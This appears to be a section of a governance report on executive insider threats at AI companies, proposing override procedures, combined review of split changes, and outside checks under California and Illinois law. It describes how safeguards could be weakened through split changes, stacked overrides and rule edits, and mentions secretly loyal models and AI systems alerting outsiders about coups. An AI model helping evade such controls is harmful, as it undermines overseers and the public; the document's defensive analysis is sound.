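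Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies restrain executives less than other insiders. Executives can override controls and describe unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that would question it. Banerjee and Aarne cite the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power is dangerous without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a weakened AI model, because the company cheated on the emissions tests that regulators relied on. These three famous scandals show that executive misconduct happens, but they don't show how common it is.

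### Breaking the rules and changing them

An executive's order to loosen a filter may break no rule, because executives have the authority to decide how the product behaves. The order may also be sensible, so an investigator who finds it can't conclude that something is wrong, as they could with a forged approval, which breaks the company's rules. The earlier definition of an insider as someone who acts against the organization's stated purposes is also harder to apply to executives, because they help write those purposes.

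An order that strips a model's safeguards may arrive as official policy. For example, a chief executive might announce that customers find the model too cautious and that every team will now be judged by how rarely it refuses a request. The data team then loosens a filter, another team adds more conversations in which the model complies, and the testers drop questions that the model "wrongly" refuses. The executive doesn't have to divide up the change, because each team makes its own part of it by following instructions. A reviewer who connects the parts will find that the announced policy explains them all.

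No approval system can reliably tell an honest memo from a dishonest one. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred. But a company can require anyone proposing a policy like this to state its expected effect on each safeguard, such as a fall in refusals of weapons requests from 98 to 90 percent, and to get that figure approved. If the measured fall is much larger, the company has a reason to stop and investigate.

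### Whether the controls should bind executives

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat because they may already have, or may demand, the permissions needed to insert a secret loyalty. It concludes that security must work even against the company's most senior person.

The argument gets stronger as AI replaces engineers who might refuse an order or tell someone. Forethought describes a future chief executive who has AI systems build a secretly loyal successor without any other human knowing. It therefore wants separate human teams to control the stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

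Forethought admits there is a real risk that a leader powerful enough to abuse the controls can also abolish them, but gives several reasons to have them anyway. A company cannot unilaterally rewrite a government contract that requires the controls. Controls that cause little delay are harder to abolish because the leader has no good excuse. Many people who would misuse power might also do so only if they had an easy opportunity. Forethought offers no data for this last claim, but if it is right, even a control that a determined executive could remove would prevent some abuse.

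There is also a good case for leaving executives free to act. They are accountable to the board, customers and courts for the product, while a reviewer who blocks a release may not be accountable for the consequences. Executives sometimes have to act within hours, and they may have good reason to loosen a safeguard, for example if the model refuses to tell nurses about safe doses. A reviewer can misuse a veto too, by holding up a release to win an unrelated argument. Forethought itself warns that overcautious rules can have significant downsides, which make the rules easier for someone seeking power to remove.

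A company can avoid much of this conflict by requiring an executive to get a second person's approval only for changes that weaken a safeguard. One executive could then pause a training run, withdraw a model or restore the last approved version alone. Most emergencies that threaten the public probably call for actions like these. When an urgent problem does require weakening a safeguard, a second person on call can usually approve the change within minutes.

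### How an override should work

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a classifier starts blocking hospitals' questions about drug overdoses. A good override might go like this:

1. The head of product asks to exempt the affected hospitals, and no one else, and states which protection they will lose.
2. A security officer who reports to a different executive agrees. Each signs with a personal key.
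3. The system notifies a committee of the board before the exemption takes effect.
4. The exemption ends after 48 hours. Renewing it takes two new signatures, at least one from someone who did not sign before.
5. Within a week, people who took no part in the decision check whether there was an emergency and read a sample of what the model told the hospitals.

Separate reporting lines offer little protection when the chief executive makes the request. The second signature should come from an officer whom the board appoints and the chief executive cannot dismiss or punish alone. If the chief executive chairs the board, the notice should go to a committee that excludes him. The committee also needs its own copy of each notice, stored where the company's administrators cannot edit it.

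Automatic expiry of an override works for a classifier, but much less well for training. If someone suspends a data filter for two days during a run, the filter comes back on the third day, but the model has already learned from the unfiltered data. The system should therefore keep every checkpoint trained during or after the override, and every model built from those checkpoints, marked until somebody has reviewed the override's effect.

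That review has to be quick. If a run costs $2 million a day and continues during a week-long review, the company will have spent another $14 million, and the reviewers will be under heavy pressure to say the data was harmless. Pausing the run, or reviewing the data within a day, makes it easier for them to reject the checkpoint.

Administrators also need limits. If the launcher checks each approver's signature itself, someone who runs the approval system cannot start a job by entering a false approval. This works only if that person also cannot issue signing keys or alter the launcher. Administrators will occasionally need broad emergency access to repair a broken system, and that access should require two people and expire like any other override.

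Changes to the approval rules need at least as much protection as the changes they govern. Otherwise an executive could remove filters from the list of things that need approval on Monday and loosen one on Tuesday. Changing a rule should require the approvals that the current rule demands, and a weaker rule should take effect only after a delay of perhaps two weeks, so that people who were notified can object. Replacing an approver should count as a rule change, since an executive who cannot change the rule may try to replace an approver instead. An emergency can justify skipping a control once but hardly ever justifies deleting it, so nobody should be able to change the rules through the emergency path.

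Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes to the commitments in its safety roadmap, with reasons. In May 2026, for instance, the company moved the deadline for part of its research on extreme security from May 15 to September 30, saying it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements first. Outsiders can judge that explanation, but the log does not let them object before a change takes effect.

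### When exceptions add up

Emergency exceptions can form a split change. Suppose that in March a data filter breaks and two managers suspend it for three days to keep a training run going. In April the testing computers fail, and the same managers let the model skip part of a safety test. In May an important customer needs the model by Friday, so they waive the release threshold. Each override has two signatures from separate reporting lines, expires on time and gets a review. The company still releases a model that learned from unfiltered data and skipped the part of the test that might have shown the damage.

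Linked review should therefore include overrides along with ordinary changes. Whoever reviews the May request should see the March and April exceptions beside it, even though both have officially ended.

Repeated overrides of one safeguard can also defeat a time limit. Ten three-day overrides in a 90-day quarter leave the safeguard off for a third of the time. The company can count how many days each safeguard has been off since its last full review, and require a new one once the total reaches, say, six days. It should count by safeguard rather than by requester, because several executives could take turns requesting overrides.

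A high number of overrides usually has an innocent explanation. If a classifier blocks hospitals every weekend, the classifier is probably faulty, and the staff who override it are doing their jobs. The company should repair the classifier or change the rule openly, because people who sign the same exception every week will stop thinking about what they sign.

### What the law requires in late 2026

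Executives can rewrite a company's policies but not the law. Forethought notes that laws are harder to remove than internal policies, though also harder to establish.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes insiders, but the act does not prescribe two-party review or any other particular control.

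The word "unauthorized" leaves a large gap. An administrator who forges an approval to change a model has made an unauthorized modification, but an executive who first changes the rules and then alters the model under them can argue that the company authorized everything.

Other parts of the act make that maneuver more visible. A developer must follow its own framework and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Companies can still abandon those practices if they do so publicly. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy, so a control that appears only in the voluntary policy probably has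 less legal protection. The maximum fine under the act is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers.

Illinois's act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act repeats California's wording on unauthorized modification and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

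Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to include insiders among the threats their security must address.

Neither state act requires anyone to review related changes together. The closest duty is to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A good review could reveal the combined effect of a split change, but the company could also satisfy the duty with tests that miss that effect.

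Two other provisions could let a split change go unreported. Developers must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but they decide what counts as substantial. If a company compares each update only with the previous one, ten small changes may never trigger a report. Tampering with weights is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers a split change before anyone is hurt may not have to tell the state.

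Both acts define catastrophic risk as a serious threat of harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that only helps with ordinary card fraud would not meet that definition.

A company can close part of the gap by putting combined review into its published framework. It would then have a legal duty to carry out the reviews, at least for safeguards against catastrophic risks. An executive who wanted to drop the reviews would have to publish the change and give a reason. This requires very little beyond the reviews themselves, though a company may resist taking on a legal duty it could have avoided.

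### What outsiders can see and stop

Executives have power over the careers of nearly everyone inside the company who might object, so some checks should come from people they cannot easily dismiss.

| Outside check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | What managers report, plus notices sent to it directly | A great deal, if it is willing to overrule or replace the chief executive |
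| Embedded evaluator | Models and internal records while work is under way | Whatever its agreement with the company allows |
| External auditor | Mostly records of past decisions | Nothing directly |
| Whistleblower | The work that this person does or hears about | Nothing directly, but can alert someone who has the power |

Forethought recommends strong, independent boards. Anthropic gives its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, the unredacted version of its safety roadmap. The roadmap describes the company's plans, but not individual actions such as suspending a filter. A board that meets four times a year could miss an entire split change unless it receives override notices directly. It also needs few enough notices to read, because directors can investigate three a month but will ignore 300.

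Embedded evaluators could look at the work much earlier. Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access, covering who pays the evaluators, what they need to see and how to protect their independence. Its roadmap does not mention giving evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release.

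To catch split changes, evaluators most need access to the change and override records. With access only to the finished model, they would have as much trouble finding hidden behavior as other testers. The company can presumably end their access early, so the agreement should require it to tell the board, and preferably the public, if it does.

The auditors required by Illinois will have more formal independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. Auditors are entitled to see all the materials they reasonably need, although a developer may make them read them on its premises without taking copies. They must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough power. An auditor could reasonably ask for a list of every override an executive requested,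 with the name of the person who could have refused it.

But the audit checks compliance with the act and the company's own framework, so a company that never promised combined review can pass without doing any. The audit is also annual, so a split change that begins just after one audit and takes four months could be in a released model for eight months before the next. After the audit, the developer publishes a redacted report, and the auditor has no power to withdraw the model.

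Whistleblowers can act much sooner, but the state acts give special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer whose manager tells her to loosen a filter might not, and would have to rely on more general whistleblower law. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, although contractors may write or label training data.

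An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone who has seen one harmless-looking part of a split change will rarely have enough evidence. The people who link changes across teams are much more likely to have it, so a company should make sure they qualify for protection.

California law strongly protects employees who do qualify. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

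Both states require large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer accused in a report does not receive it. That exclusion may fail in a split change, because an employee who reports a strange cut to a safety test may not know which executive wanted it, and the report would then go to that executive. A company could avoid this by first sending reports about safeguards to an independent board committee, which would decide which officers should see them.

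Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would matter more if AI agents replaced the engineers who might otherwise speak up. An executive could order the company to train this behavior out of the agents, so the behavior needs the same protection as any other safeguard.

### Who answers for the combined effect

Critics could object that so many signatures leave nobody responsible. The four-part example might have eight authors and approvers, plus two people who signed an override and a board committee that received a notice. If the model causes harm, each of them can truthfully say their part looked reasonable, and the executive can say everyone agreed. Extra signatures may also make people less careful, because each can count on somebody else, as some reviewers in *Less is More* did.

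The remedy is to make one named officer answer for the combined effect of the changes without letting that officer approve it alone. Before each release, the officer would sign a short statement that lists what has changed since the approved reference, which overrides took place and which safeguards are weaker as a result, and explains why the outcome is acceptable. The release would still need all the other approvals.

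A senior safety officer would be a better choice to sign than the chief executive, provided that the board has to agree to the officer's appointment or dismissal. The chief executive already answers for the company, but may be the insider and will rarely have time to read the records. If the officer refuses to sign, the chief executive can ask the board to overrule the refusal in writing. The company can then still make a difficult decision quickly, with a record of who made it.

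This officer could become a scapegoat. Their signature provides very little assurance if they get 400 pages to review just one hour before the release. The officer needs staff, access to the change records from the start, and the right to delay a release. An auditor can check whether that right is real by asking how many releases the officer has delayed and what happened to the officer afterwards.
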